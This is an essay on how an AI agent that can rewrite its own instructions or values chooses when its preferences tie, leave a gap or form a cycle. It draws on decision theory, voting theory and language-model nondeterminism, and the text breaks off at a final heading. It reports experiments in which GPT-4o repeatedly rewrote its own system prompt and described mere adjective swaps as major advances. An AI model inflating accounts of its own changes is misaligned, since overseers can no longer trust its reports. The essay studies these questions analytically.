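# Implementation details as tie-breakers when an AI's preferences do not settle how it should change itself

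## How preferences can leave a self-modification undecided

Self-modification is when an agent changes its own values, instructions, weights or design, or builds a replacement for itself. The version that would exist after the change is its successor. We would expect an agent to make such a change if it prefers the successor to its present self, and otherwise to leave itself alone. But its preferences may not settle the choice, because it may value two versions of itself equally, have no ranking of them, or rank several in a circle. The agent will still do something, and what it does will then depend on an implementation detail, which is a feature of its construction or operation that affects its behaviour but is not part of its preferences. Examples include the order in which a prompt lists the options and the random draw by which a language model selects its next word. Whatever settles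 the choice is called the tie-breaker.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes that design as the theoretical upper limit and says language models made the idea practical, because a system that reasons in ordinary language can also rewrite itself in ordinary language. Some systems can now rewrite their values too. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents work under a written set of values, which they may revise as they go in part of the study.

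In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models from 2024 and 2025 tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Each of the 54 runs began with an empty prompt. The model read its current prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. When it adopted a draft, it wrote a handover message to its successor. When the task was to become better, the model had to decide what "better" meant. Both Claude models stopped on their own in every run, usually within a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in one of its nine runs, and when Stroganov let another continue, it was still rewriting its prompt at version 101.

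A simpler case, used here as the running example, is an assistant whose instructions, version A, ask it to be candid, kind and cautious without ranking the three. Its options are to keep A, to adopt version B, which puts candour above kindness, or to adopt version C, which puts caution above both.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this kind of choice formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In one version of the model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function (the rule that assigns numbers to outcomes) that it will use from the next step on. The agent can stay unchanged by selecting the utility function it already has. They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of the change and scores the future by its current utility function. An agent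 that scored the future by its new utility function could easily cheat. For example, a chess program that found a bug in its interface could set its utility to the maximum for every position and count that as success. So the assistant should judge B and C by the values it has under A.

The agents that Everitt and colleagues study assign a number to every option. Their preferences leave a choice open only when two options share the highest number, in which case they may break the tie arbitrarily. Agents whose preferences cannot be reduced to numbers can be left undecided in other ways.

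### Ties, gaps and circles

Suppose the assistant has no preference between A and B. It may be indifferent, meaning it values them exactly equally, so any small improvement to one would make the assistant prefer that one. Or it may have a preferential gap, meaning it would still have no preference if one of them got slightly better.

The small-improvement test is the standard way to tell indifference from a preferential gap. Thornley (2023) explains it in *There are no coherence theorems* with two examples. In the first, an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If one pot gets an eleventh bill, the agent prefers that pot, so it was indifferent before. In the second, the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may well leave the agent still without a preference, in which case it had a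 preferential gap.

Let B+ be version B with a spelling mistake corrected. The assistant definitely prefers B+ to B, but only slightly. If it still has no preference between B+ and A, it was not indifferent between B and A, because otherwise it would prefer anything better than B to A. (This step assumes that the agent's preferences fit together in the usual way, so it is weaker for an agent with cyclic preferences.) If the assistant does prefer B+ to A, indifference between B and A is the natural interpretation, although strictly speaking every improvement to B, however slight, would need to have the same effect. The improvement has to be small because a large enough one would make the assistant prefer B+ to A even if there had been a gap between B and A rather than indifference.

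Watching what the agent takes can't replace the test, because an agent that must take something will do so whether or not it has a preference. Thornley points out that an arbitrary choice between two options is no evidence of indifference between them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) includes insensitivity to some small changes in its definition of a gap, since otherwise it would be hard to find any practical difference between a gap and indifference.

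The assistant's indecision may not be mere ignorance of which version is better. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, gives an example meant to exclude ignorance. A diner tastes rocky road ice cream and mango sorbet and finds neither tastier. Extra marshmallows improve the rocky road, but the diner still finds neither tastier. Since the diner is the authority on what tastes best to the diner, there is no hidden fact to discover. The reasons have run out "structurally", in Chang's word. (Chang does not infer that the desserts are incomparable. She thinks two things can be comparable even if they are not equal and neither is better. The definition of a gap used here is compatible with her view and with incomparability.) The assistant's case is less clear than the diner's, because how users fare under B is partly a question of fact, and more testing might close some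 of what looks like a gap. But a conflict between candour and kindness could easily remain even with all the evidence.

Preferences can also form a cycle, in which the assistant prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This could happen if the assistant focused on a different consideration in each comparison. It might prefer A to B because A looks kinder, B to C because C hedges a lot and B looks more candid, and C to A because C looks safer. Each judgement is sensible on its own. How often real language models have cyclic preferences is an empirical question.

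All of these are undetermined choices, meaning that the agent's preferences do not single out one of the available options. Ordinarily, an agent may choose any option to which it prefers no other available option. If the assistant has a tie or a gap between A and B, and likes C less than either, this rule permits both A and B. If it has the cycle, the rule permits nothing, because for every version there is another that it prefers. Gustafsson considers a laxer rule, which excludes an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything that it beats. Under this rule, even circular preferences can exclude many options. The rule permits A, B and C, but it would exclude a version D that lied to users and that the assistant liked less than the other three.

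### What "the agent's verdict" can mean

The assistant's verdict on version B can mean what its preferences imply, what it says when asked, or what it does (which version is running afterwards). What it says and does, whatever the cause, is its behavioral verdict. All three agree if the preferences single out one option and the system works as it should. When the preferences don't settle the choice, they imply no verdict, but the assistant can still announce a decision and carry it out.

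Stroganov's experiments show how far the three can diverge. When the models were tasked with improving themselves, GPT-4o described change after change as a significant advance. At one step it announced a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly replaced adjectives, for example changing "Innovative" to "Pioneering". Stroganov then audited a sample of the adopted changes. For each, he had the model answer one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one, then asked the same model, running under the old prompt, which answer was better. He presented each pair in both orders and counted a judgement only if it was the same both times. GPT-4o's judgement flipped with the order in all 20 comparisons. In 18 comparisons, GPT-5.1 favoured the old version eight times and the new one three times, so it had been adopting successors that it tended to rate below their predecessors.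 Claude Opus 4.5 did best, favouring the successor in seven of ten comparisons.

The audit measures the models' preferences only indirectly. It compares single answers, so it could miss a change that matters only in rare conversations. A judgement that flips when the order of the answers changes could reflect a tie, a gap in the model's preferences, or a weak preference outweighed by the effect of the order. The audit does show that a confident explanation is poor evidence of an underlying preference, since a model that has merely picked (taken an option that nothing favoured over the rest) can still explain its decision fluently.

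### The money pump

The best-known argument that an agent should fix its circular preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent makes willingly but that leaves it strictly poorer. In Gustafsson's version, a newly appointed professor in 1955 ranks three contracts in a circle and pays the dean $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers. After three swaps, he has his original contract back and has lost $60.

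The same can be done to the assistant. It prefers version A to B by some margin, so to have A rather than B it would accept some cut, perhaps a tiny one, in its computing time for checking answers. Let A− be version A with that cut. The assistant trades A for C, then C for B, then B for A−, each time getting a version it prefers to the one it gives up.

Foresight stops this version of the pump. An assistant that knows all the offers in advance can see that it would accept the last one, so that moving from C to B really means ending up with A−. It prefers C to that, and stops at C. Gustafsson's repair is to change the order of the offers. The assistant has A, and the first offer is to give up a little checking time at once and keep A with no further offers, which amounts to taking A−. If it declines, it may swap A for B. If it declines that as well, it may swap A for C. Now reason backwards:

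- At the last offer it would take C, because it prefers C to A.
- At the middle offer it is therefore really deciding between B and C, and would take B.
- At the first offer it is really deciding between A− and B, and takes A−.

The AI has paid to keep instructions that it could have kept for free by declining every offer, even though it knew the whole arrangement from the start.

Gaps are less dangerous to their owner. An agent with a gap between A and B, and another between B and A−, might trade A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off without ever making a trade it disprefers, but it doesn't have to. Under a policy Thornley proposes, the agent avoids this loss by never taking an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Given a few assumptions, including that the agent knows what offers are coming, the policy never requires it to go against a preference. An agent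 can therefore protect itself without closing its gaps, which weakens the case for expecting consolidation, the process by which conflicting or incomplete preferences become a settled, consistent set.

An agent with circular preferences could try to avoid exploitation by revising them, and this is a real option for a self-modifying agent. Gustafsson holds preferences fixed throughout his examples, and he thinks that needing different preferences to avoid exploitation concedes that something was wrong with the original ones. His claim is about what rationality requires. He does not say that circular preferences are likely to do harm in practice, or that anyone is likely to meet an exploiter like the dean in his example.

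The money pump argument also does not determine which consistent ordering to adopt. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), runs the argument with pizza toppings and says that at least six consistent orderings of three toppings would stop the loss. For the assistant, two of those six put A first, two put B first and two put C first. Choosing the smallest repair does not settle which option comes first, because reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle and keeps the other two. Reversing the preference for C over A puts A first, reversing A over B puts B first, and reversing B over C puts C first. To favour one of these repairs, one would need to know how strong each preference is, if it has a strength.

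### Grace's puzzle

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has questioned whether an agent caught in a money pump has reason to mind its loss, even though the loss is plain to an onlooker.

The assistant can judge its position after the three trades in two ways. If it compares A− with A directly, it finds that it is worse off. If it goes trade by trade, it finds that each trade was an improvement, because it prefers C to A, B to C, and A− to B. Both judgments rest only on its own preferences, so why should it reform because of one and ignore the other?

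Grace further argues that a small inconsistency can spread. For example, someone might be indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. They could buy an apple for two dollars and sell it for one, content with each trade, and end up a dollar poorer. The reverse trades would leave them a dollar richer but no more content. After enough repetitions, any sum of money is as good as any other, and so is anything else that has a price. Grace likens this to logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent with such preferences can judge that it would be better to become more coherent, but also that it would be better to become less coherent.

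The running example has a similar problem. If the assistant compares the three one-step repairs only by which version each would leave in charge, it prefers the repair that ends in C to the one that ends in A, B to C, and A to B. Its preferences among the repairs are therefore circular, just like its preferences among the versions.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists several conditions that must hold before exposure to loss would lead an agent to change its own preferences. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, and the danger must be large enough to bother with. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money is good because the loss is equivalent to a series of good exchanges. The page's tentative estimate is that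 some pressure towards coherence exists, though it is possibly so weak that it often makes no difference.

Grace has doubts about the puzzle too. People with slightly inconsistent preferences do not seem to regard everything as equally good, and they seem to her to grow more coherent over time. She also allows that the incoherence might affect only some preferences, though she has not worked out when this would happen. For example, the assistant could have circular preferences among A, B and C while consistently preferring all three to D, the version that lies, and more checking time to less.

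An agent that cares about where it ends up can compare its present state with its state three trades ago, and if it also dislikes waste as such, it has a reason to stop trading. Designers would presumably want their systems to have that dislike. This is a fairly good reply to the puzzle, but it explains only why the agent would stop going round, not where it would stop. AI Impacts' suggestion that reformed agents will tend to resemble their former selves with less conflict doesn't settle this either. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, and that is likely to end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve. That sounds right as a rough expectation, but nothing in the creature's original preferences favors twelve over eleven or fourteen. Similarly, by a simple count of preferences kept, the assistant's three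 repairs are equally close to its starting point.

Suppose the assistant does consolidate, and settles on C because the prompt happened to list C first. Is C the assistant's own decision, or only something that happened to it? Could anyone who knew its preferences and the details of its set-up have predicted C, or arranged for it to settle on A instead?

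## Why something other than preference must then decide

The assistant prefers version A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose someone renames the versions, so that the old A is now called B, the old B is called C, and the old C is called A. Under the new names, the assistant prefers B to C, C to A, and A to B, which is the same cycle of preferences as before.

It follows that the cycle can't single out a version. Suppose a rule uses only the preferences and always returns one version, say A. After the shuffle, that version is called B, so a rule that ignores names must now return B. But the three preferences are the same as before, so the rule must also return A, which is a contradiction. Starting with B or C leads to the same contradiction, because the shuffle changes every version's name.

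A rule that returns probabilities can avoid the contradiction. Its answer must also stay the same after the shuffle, so A, B and C each get a probability of one third. If the assistant has only two versions and no preference between them, swapping their names changes nothing, so each gets one half. A rule can also return all three versions, as Gustafsson's laxer rule did, or none of them. Either way, something else has to determine which version runs afterwards.

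### The same result in voting theory

Suppose the assistant's cycle comes from three considerations that each get one vote. Kindness ranks the versions A, B, C, candour ranks them B, C, A, and caution ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) discuss an election with these three ballots in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*. They point out that two basic fairness conditions, anonymity and neutrality, force a three-way tie. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who cast which ballot, and neutrality means that it doesn't matter what the candidates are called. No resolute voting rule, meaning one that always names exactly one winner, can meet both conditions in this election.

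Two voters and two options are enough to cause the problem. If one voter prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A, swapping the options' names gives the same two ballots in the opposite order. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) uses this example as a short proof of the conflict and extends it to a general test. A fair rule can choose an option only if every renaming of the options that leaves the tally of ballots unchanged also leaves that option's name unchanged.

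The conflict arises only for some numbers of voters and options. Ozkes and Sanver (2020) cite Hervé Moulin's exact condition in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*. With n voters and m options, an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists if and only if m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n that are greater than one. Majority rule meets all three requirements for three voters and two options, but no rule does for three voters and three options, because 3 is a divisor of 3.

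For three voters and four options, the condition also allows a rule, because no sum of threes makes four. But that rule could require the assistant to adopt a version that lies to users. Suppose this version is the fourth option, D, and all three considerations rank it last. Rotating the names of A, B and C leaves the tally unchanged and moves all three of them, so D is the only option that passes Xia's test, and the rule must choose it. Requiring efficiency excludes this outcome, because an efficient rule never chooses an option if every voter prefers the same alternative. Moulin's condition then becomes stricter (n must have no prime divisor less than or equal to m), and three voters with four options fail it.

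The proof for the bare cycle needs the same repair once D is an option. Preferences alone do distinguish D, which the assistant likes least, from the other versions, but they can't single out one of the three that it might sensibly adopt.

Practical voting rules avoid the problem by giving up one of the fairness conditions. Xia describes two common methods: agenda tie-breaking, which gives up neutrality by using a ranking of the options fixed in advance, and fixed-voter tie-breaking, which gives up anonymity by following the ballot of one voter named in advance. The assistant could likewise take whichever version comes first in its prompt, or let candour decide whenever its three considerations deadlock. If the assistant cares most about candour in such cases, that is one of its preferences, and the choice was never undetermined. If a programmer just happened to put candour first in the code,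 it is an implementation detail.

### When the options are not alike

Many real choices lack perfect symmetry. If the assistant's preference for A over B were much stronger than the other two, renaming the versions would move the strong preference to a different pair, and a rule could use that difference to choose a version.

Suppose that there are five considerations instead of three. Two rank the versions A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. The majorities still form a cycle, with A beating B by three to two, B beating C by four to one, and C beating A by three to two. But Moulin's condition now allows a fair and decisive rule, even with efficiency added. Here are three methods the assistant could use:

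- Ozkes and Sanver describe iterative plurality, which keeps the options with the most first places, drops the rest, and counts again until nothing changes. This eliminates C, and A then beats B by three to two.
- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. B wins with six points, against five for A and four for C.
- A maximal lottery gives A a probability of three fifths, and B and C one fifth each.

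Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, explain maximal lotteries through a game. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option wins the majority vote collects the margin of victory from the other. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random that at least breaks even on average, whatever the other player does, and at least one always exists. In the five-vote example, a player who uses the lottery above against an opponent who always names B wins 1 point with probability 3/5 and loses 3 points with probability 1/5, which averages to zero. In the symmetric cycle, the maximal lottery gives each version a one-third chance.

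All three methods use only the rankings, and they treat the considerations alike and the versions alike. But one returns A, another returns B, and the third returns a set of odds. So even without the symmetry, the assistant still needs something beyond its rankings to choose a method.

The assistant might have reasons for its choice of method. Brandl and Brandt prove that maximal lotteries are the only method within a broad class to meet two consistency requirements. First, if two separate groups of voters would each choose a certain lottery, the combined group must choose it too. Second, adding near-copies of an option must not change the other options' chances, and the copies must share their probability as they would in a vote among themselves. Someone who finds both requirements compelling has a good argument for maximal lotteries, but accepting the requirements is a further commitment.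 *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) also illustrates an awkward feature of the method. If A and B are the only options and a majority prefers A, B has no chance. If the assistant's menu also includes an option C that loses to B but beats A, B's chance rises to a third, so whoever writes the menu could give B a chance just by adding C.

Methods that name a single winner have a similar weakness. Holliday and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, that a method name one winner only in elections without the kind of symmetry that forces a tie. They prove that, for anonymous and neutral methods, even this requirement conflicts with the modest principle that a winning option should remain among the winners when a newcomer it beats head to head joins. So a method of this kind that names one winner whenever symmetry allows will sometimes drop a winning option because an option it beats has joined.

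Preferential gaps can be lopsided too. Suppose the menu is A, B and B+, which is B with its spelling mistake corrected, and the assistant has a gap between A and each of the other two. It won't choose B, because it prefers B+. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a rational agent's choice as a selection from the set of options that no other option dominates, which here are A and B+. A rule that selected B+ because it is preferred to something on the menu and A isn't would depend on the menu happening to include an inferior copy of B+. If the menu also included A−, the version of A with less time for checking answers, A would be preferred to something too.

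Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, separates telling contestants apart from ordering them, for tie-breaking in general, from chess tournaments to elections. The data determine which contestants are interchangeable, meaning that some renaming puts one in the other's place and leaves all the data unchanged. Any reasonable rule that produces a strict ranking must then add an order among the interchangeable contestants, and also among tied groups that the data distinguish. So even if the assistant can distinguish B+ from A, it still needs a rule for which to put first, and that rule, however sensible, is an addition to its preferences.

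### Does the system have to act?

The argument so far has assumed that one version ends up running. But an undecided assistant might get stuck like Buridan's ass, the hungry donkey that starves midway between two equal bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, reviews several attempts to explain the story away. Indifference can describe the donkey's state before it moves but can't explain why it went left. Some philosophers insist that there must be a small, unnoticed difference in value, while others appeal to influences the donkey isn't aware of, such as sunlight falling on one of the bowls. Champagne rejects both and thinks it more plausible that agents have a distinct power to pick. He objects that a cause like the sunlight would turn picking into choosing, but this seems to confuse causes with reasons. Sunlight can cause the donkey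 to go to one bowl without making it like the sunlit food any better, and in that case the sunlight is a tie-breaker in the sense used here. There is even less need to posit a special power for a computer program, because the relevant line of code or random draw can often be found.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues in *Buridan's Principle* (2012) that the donkey could starve. He places it somewhere on a line between the bales and asks where it will be after a given time. If it starts at either bale, it stays there. Lamport assumes that the donkey, as a physical system, is continuous, so a small enough change in its starting point makes only a small change in its later position. As the starting point moves from the left bale to the right, the later position must therefore pass through every point in between. So there are some starting points from which the donkey reaches neither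 bale in the given time, however long that is, even if it is long enough for the donkey to starve.

Lamport's general principle is that no system can guarantee to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuous input. This holds however Buridan's donkey decides, so a cleverer procedure doesn't help. A policy of going left whenever it can't decide fails because the donkey must first decide whether it can decide. Adding noise doesn't help either. Random vibrations make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but a vibration is as likely to keep a randomly placed ball on the edge as to knock it off.

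Lamport's problem is different from the symmetry problem, though the two are easy to confuse, as one commenter on the forum post *Buridan's ass and the psychological origins of objective probability* complains. The symmetry proof concerns what preferences can determine, even for an agent with unlimited time. Lamport's argument is about deciding in time, and it doesn't require equal preferences. For example, a driver at a railway crossing may strongly prefer crossing early to waiting, and waiting to being hit, but still hesitate too long.

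Engineers know the problem from circuits called arbiters, which must reach a yes-or-no decision about a continuous quantity. For example, a computer may have to determine whether an outside device has signalled for attention. If the signal is changing when the computer checks it, the circuit can enter a metastable state, an in-between condition that may last for some time. Lamport's example is a wire at 2.5 volts in a machine where zero volts means 0 and five volts means 1. Some circuits may read it as 0 and others as 1, with unpredictable results. He thinks some computers probably failed this way once or twice a week before designers recognised the problem.

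Designers can't eliminate the risk, but they can make it negligible by allowing a few more instructions' worth of time. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that the decision is still unmade falls exponentially as the time allowed increases. Most steps in a computer avoid the problem because their input is already discrete. By the time a circuit reads a stored bit, the bit's voltage is clearly in the range for 0 or the range for 1.

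This answers most of the worry about the assistant. If its program compares stored scores for A and B and finds them equal, it goes on to the next instruction without getting stuck. Lamport's principle would matter more if the assistant adopted whichever version's test results arrived first, since two sets of results can arrive at almost the same moment. Even then, a long delay should be very rare. A delay seems likelier to come from a model reasoning back and forth about A and B until it reaches its output limit.

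If the deadline passes without a decision, the assistant is still running version A. Designers would need to make sure that a new version takes over only once it is complete, or a missed deadline could leave it half-installed, like Lamport's driver stopped on the tracks. The assistant has no neutral way to abstain, because keeping version A is one of the options and failing to decide has the same result as choosing it.

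### The present version as the default

An agent can also keep its present version as a matter of policy. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, an economic theory of choice with incomplete preferences, Bewley calls this the inertia assumption, under which an agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers that alternative to the status quo. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires a proof before any rewrite, follows much the same policy.

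Under this policy, an assistant with a gap between A and B keeps whichever it starts with, so two assistants with the same preferences can end up with different options only because they started with them. In software, a single character can determine whether a program follows this policy. A program that installs B if B's score is greater than A's keeps A when the scores are equal, but changing `>` to `>=` makes it install B instead.

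So an assistant that keeps turning down changes may not value its present self at all. Behavioural economists usually explain why people hold on to what they have by supposing that their preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, argues that unchanging preferences can explain this behaviour instead. Gerasimou (2015) likewise models both status quo bias and the tendency to put off choosing with a single set of incomplete preferences that do not depend on what the agent currently has. On either account, an assistant could keep A because it does not prefer any alternative.

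Not every system favours its present version. GPT-4o, which kept replacing its own prompt in Stroganov's experiments, leaned the other way.

Inertia also doesn't settle a cycle, which Gerasimou's model assumes preferences do not contain. The assistant prefers C to A, so inertia lets it move from A to C, then to B, and then back to A. If it never looks ahead, it keeps going until something external stops it, such as a limit on the number of changes. A limit of ten leaves it with C, eleven with B, and twelve with A, although whoever chose the limit was probably thinking about cost.

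### Drawing lots on purpose

The assistant could also choose at random. It might assign two faces of a die to each version, roll the die, and install the version that comes up. Which faces go with which version doesn't matter if the die is fair, but with a loaded die the assignment becomes another implementation detail that affects the outcome.

The assistant adopts this lottery, which makes it different from noise that happens to the assistant. A language model that produces the answer "B" through a random draw among possible next words may not have intended to leave anything to chance. When it adopts a lottery, it sets the odds, knows that A or C could just as easily have come up, and should be content to swap its die for any other fair one. With noise, the odds depend on how the model was built and run. They may be very uneven, and the model may not know the odds or even that there was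 a draw. In both cases, the draw settles which version runs.

People seem to use lotteries when they can't rank their options. *Difficult Decisions* reports an experiment designed to detect choices that no complete set of preferences could explain, and finds that such behaviour tends to go with deliberate randomisation.

An assistant that lacks a preference because of a gap can end up worse off if it decides by drawing lots. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that an agent that systematically randomises between options it can't compare may end up in a money pump, and that it can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of them. The earlier pair of trades, from A to B and then from B to A−, has a gap at each step. If the assistant tosses a fair coin each time, it has a one in four chance of ending up with A−, and if the sequence is repeated often enough, some loss is almost certain. An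 assistant that followed Bewley's inertia rule would have kept A. Randomising does no harm if the assistant is exactly indifferent between A and B, because it would then prefer B to A− and refuse the second trade.

When the assistant's preferences form a cycle, a die roll that gives each version a one-third chance can't settle the choice by itself, because the assistant will always prefer another version to the result. If the die picks B, the assistant would rather have A, and if it rolls again and gets A, it would rather have C. This is true even though the lottery looks reasonable before the roll. Compared with simply keeping A, for example, the die is as likely to produce the version the assistant prefers to A as the one it likes less. Something else must make the assistant accept the first roll, such as a policy of honouring such results or a program that installs the chosen version before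 the assistant can reconsider.

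## Which details decide in language models

Suppose a program asks the assistant whether to keep version A or replace it with version B. The program describes both versions in a prompt and requests a one-letter answer. The language model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) it could produce next, and a sampling step picks one. The program then leaves A running or installs B, depending on the token. If the assistant has no preference between A and B, some detail of these steps still determines which letter it produces.

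*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) divides an agent's operation into layers to explain why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next. Variation can enter when the system samples a token, computes token scores, assembles the prompt, reads the model's reply, or gets a response from an outside tool. A small difference in any layer can grow, because what the agent does at one step becomes part of its input at the next.

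Their account is about differences between runs, so it mostly covers transient tie-breakers, which can differ from one run to the next. Standing tie-breakers push the same way every time, and many come from the model's training or from fixed parts of the surrounding program.

### Two scores that almost tie

Let a and b be the scores for the answers "A" and "B", and suppose that every other token has a negligible chance. The usual sampling rule, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

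P(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If A leads by 0.02 and the temperature is 1, the chance of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02)), or about 50.5%. Lower temperatures magnify the lead, raising the chance of A to 55% at a temperature of 0.1 and to 88% at 0.01. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the token with the higher score, which is A.

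Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that softmax is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice. In that model, each option's total is its score plus a random shock, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. The temperature sets the size of the shocks. At temperature 1 their standard deviation is about 1.3, so when one option leads by only 0.02, the shocks almost entirely determine the choice.

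In practice, the randomness comes from a generator that computes a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number, called the seed. The program might pick A if the next number, which lies between 0 and 1, is below 0.505. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the same seed always gives the same reply, provided that the model, the prompt, the settings and the numerical computation also stay the same. But the seed still settles the choice between A and B, and whoever set it was probably not thinking about either version.

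### Why temperature 0 does not ensure repeatability

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the outcome then depends on which score is higher, however small the gap. Suppose A leads by 0.02 and a rounding error shifts the gap by 0.03 in B's favour. B now leads by 0.01, and the answer changes from A to B. At temperature 1, the same error would only lower A's chance from 50.5% to 49.8%.

These errors arise because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the computer rounds the first sum back to 10^20, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. So the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions, and a language model does an enormous number of additions to compute each score.

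Thinking Machines Lab argues that the variation comes mainly from changes in the batch of requests that a language model processes together. A server handles several users' requests at once, and the software organises its sums differently depending on how many there are. With a large batch, each processor core can do whole sums by itself. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and then combine the parts. The assistant's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. Many people instead blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the main cause, because a model that processes exactly the same batch twice normally gives exactly the same results.

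To test this, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

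In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five open-weight models at temperature 0 and found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only up to the first change in each reply. Most of the changes were swaps between leading candidates. If each token changed independently at these rates, a 200-token explanation would contain at least one change between 45% and 93% of the time. This estimate is rough because the risk is concentrated at near-ties, and many changes affect only the wording.

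The number format matters a great deal. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared its top choice at 32,640 points:

| Number format | Typical change in the gap between the top two scores | Top choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| float32 (32 bits) | 0.00001 | 0 |
| float16 (16 bits) | 0.01 | 45 |
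| bfloat16 (16 bits, less precise) | 0.08 | 320 |

An error of 0.03 would be ordinary in bfloat16, a common format for running language models, but fairly large in float16. In a float16 test where 62 choices changed, the gap was below 0.05 every time.

In bfloat16, this model's scores came in steps of 0.0625, which is too coarse to represent a lead of 0.02. After rounding, A and B would either differ by one step or tie exactly. Breaking an exact tie requires another rule, such as taking whichever token comes first in the model's vocabulary.

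Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that batching sometimes made no difference, for reasons unrelated to the question. It made none for a 512-token text at any batch size they tried. For a 384-token text, it made a difference in batches of 8 and 16 but not 32. On Apple's graphics software, the same kind of operation gave identical results in and out of a batch. So adding a paragraph to the assistant's prompt, or moving the assistant to another machine, could switch this tie-breaker on or off.

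Other hardware does not necessarily help. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) compared three Nvidia processors with one from Huawei and found variations of about the same size on all four. On each, the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were well away from 0 and 1. This follows from the softmax formula. If A led by 5 instead of 0.02, its chance at temperature 1 would be 99.3%, and an error of 0.03 would change that by only about 0.02 percentage points.

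Refusing a request is more like a decision than naming Feynman's birthplace is. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examines refusals and shows that batching can reverse them, but seldom does. In its first study, of three models, batching changed 0.51% of the labels that an automatic scorer assigned on safety questions, and 0.14% of those on tests of ability. The scorer was often wrong, and a manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were genuine.

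### Repeatable does not mean tie-free

If the assistant's provider adopts the Thinking Machines fix, the software will always add the numbers in the same order, and A will lead by 0.02 every time. Another order, equally legitimate, might have given B a lead of 0.01 every time. The fix makes the result consistent, but the assistant's preferences still don't settle the choice between A and B.

Chu and colleagues propose a system that runs the model normally but, whenever the two highest token scores are close, recomputes that step with a fixed procedure and uses the result. In their tests, this made Llama-3.1-8B fully repeatable while recomputing about 19% of its tokens. The fixed procedure has to give the same answer each time, but its answer need not be better than the one it replaces.

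Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead tried to make near-ties rarer by training models to widen the gap between their top two candidates, whichever was ahead. On a set of maths problems, this cut the share of replies that batching altered from 53.8% to 38.1%, but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Such training could turn the assistant's 0.02 lead for A into a large one without giving the assistant any new reason to favour A.

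Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to making repeatable inference the default, partly because it hides how uncertain a model is. Someone who asked the assistant 1,000 times and always got A could easily conclude that it strongly prefers A, when at temperature 1 it would have answered B nearly half the time. This is a good reason not to infer a preference from repetition alone, though repeatability is still useful for finding out what caused a particular answer. (Separating ties from weak preferences takes statistical tests designed for the purpose.)

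### The option listed first

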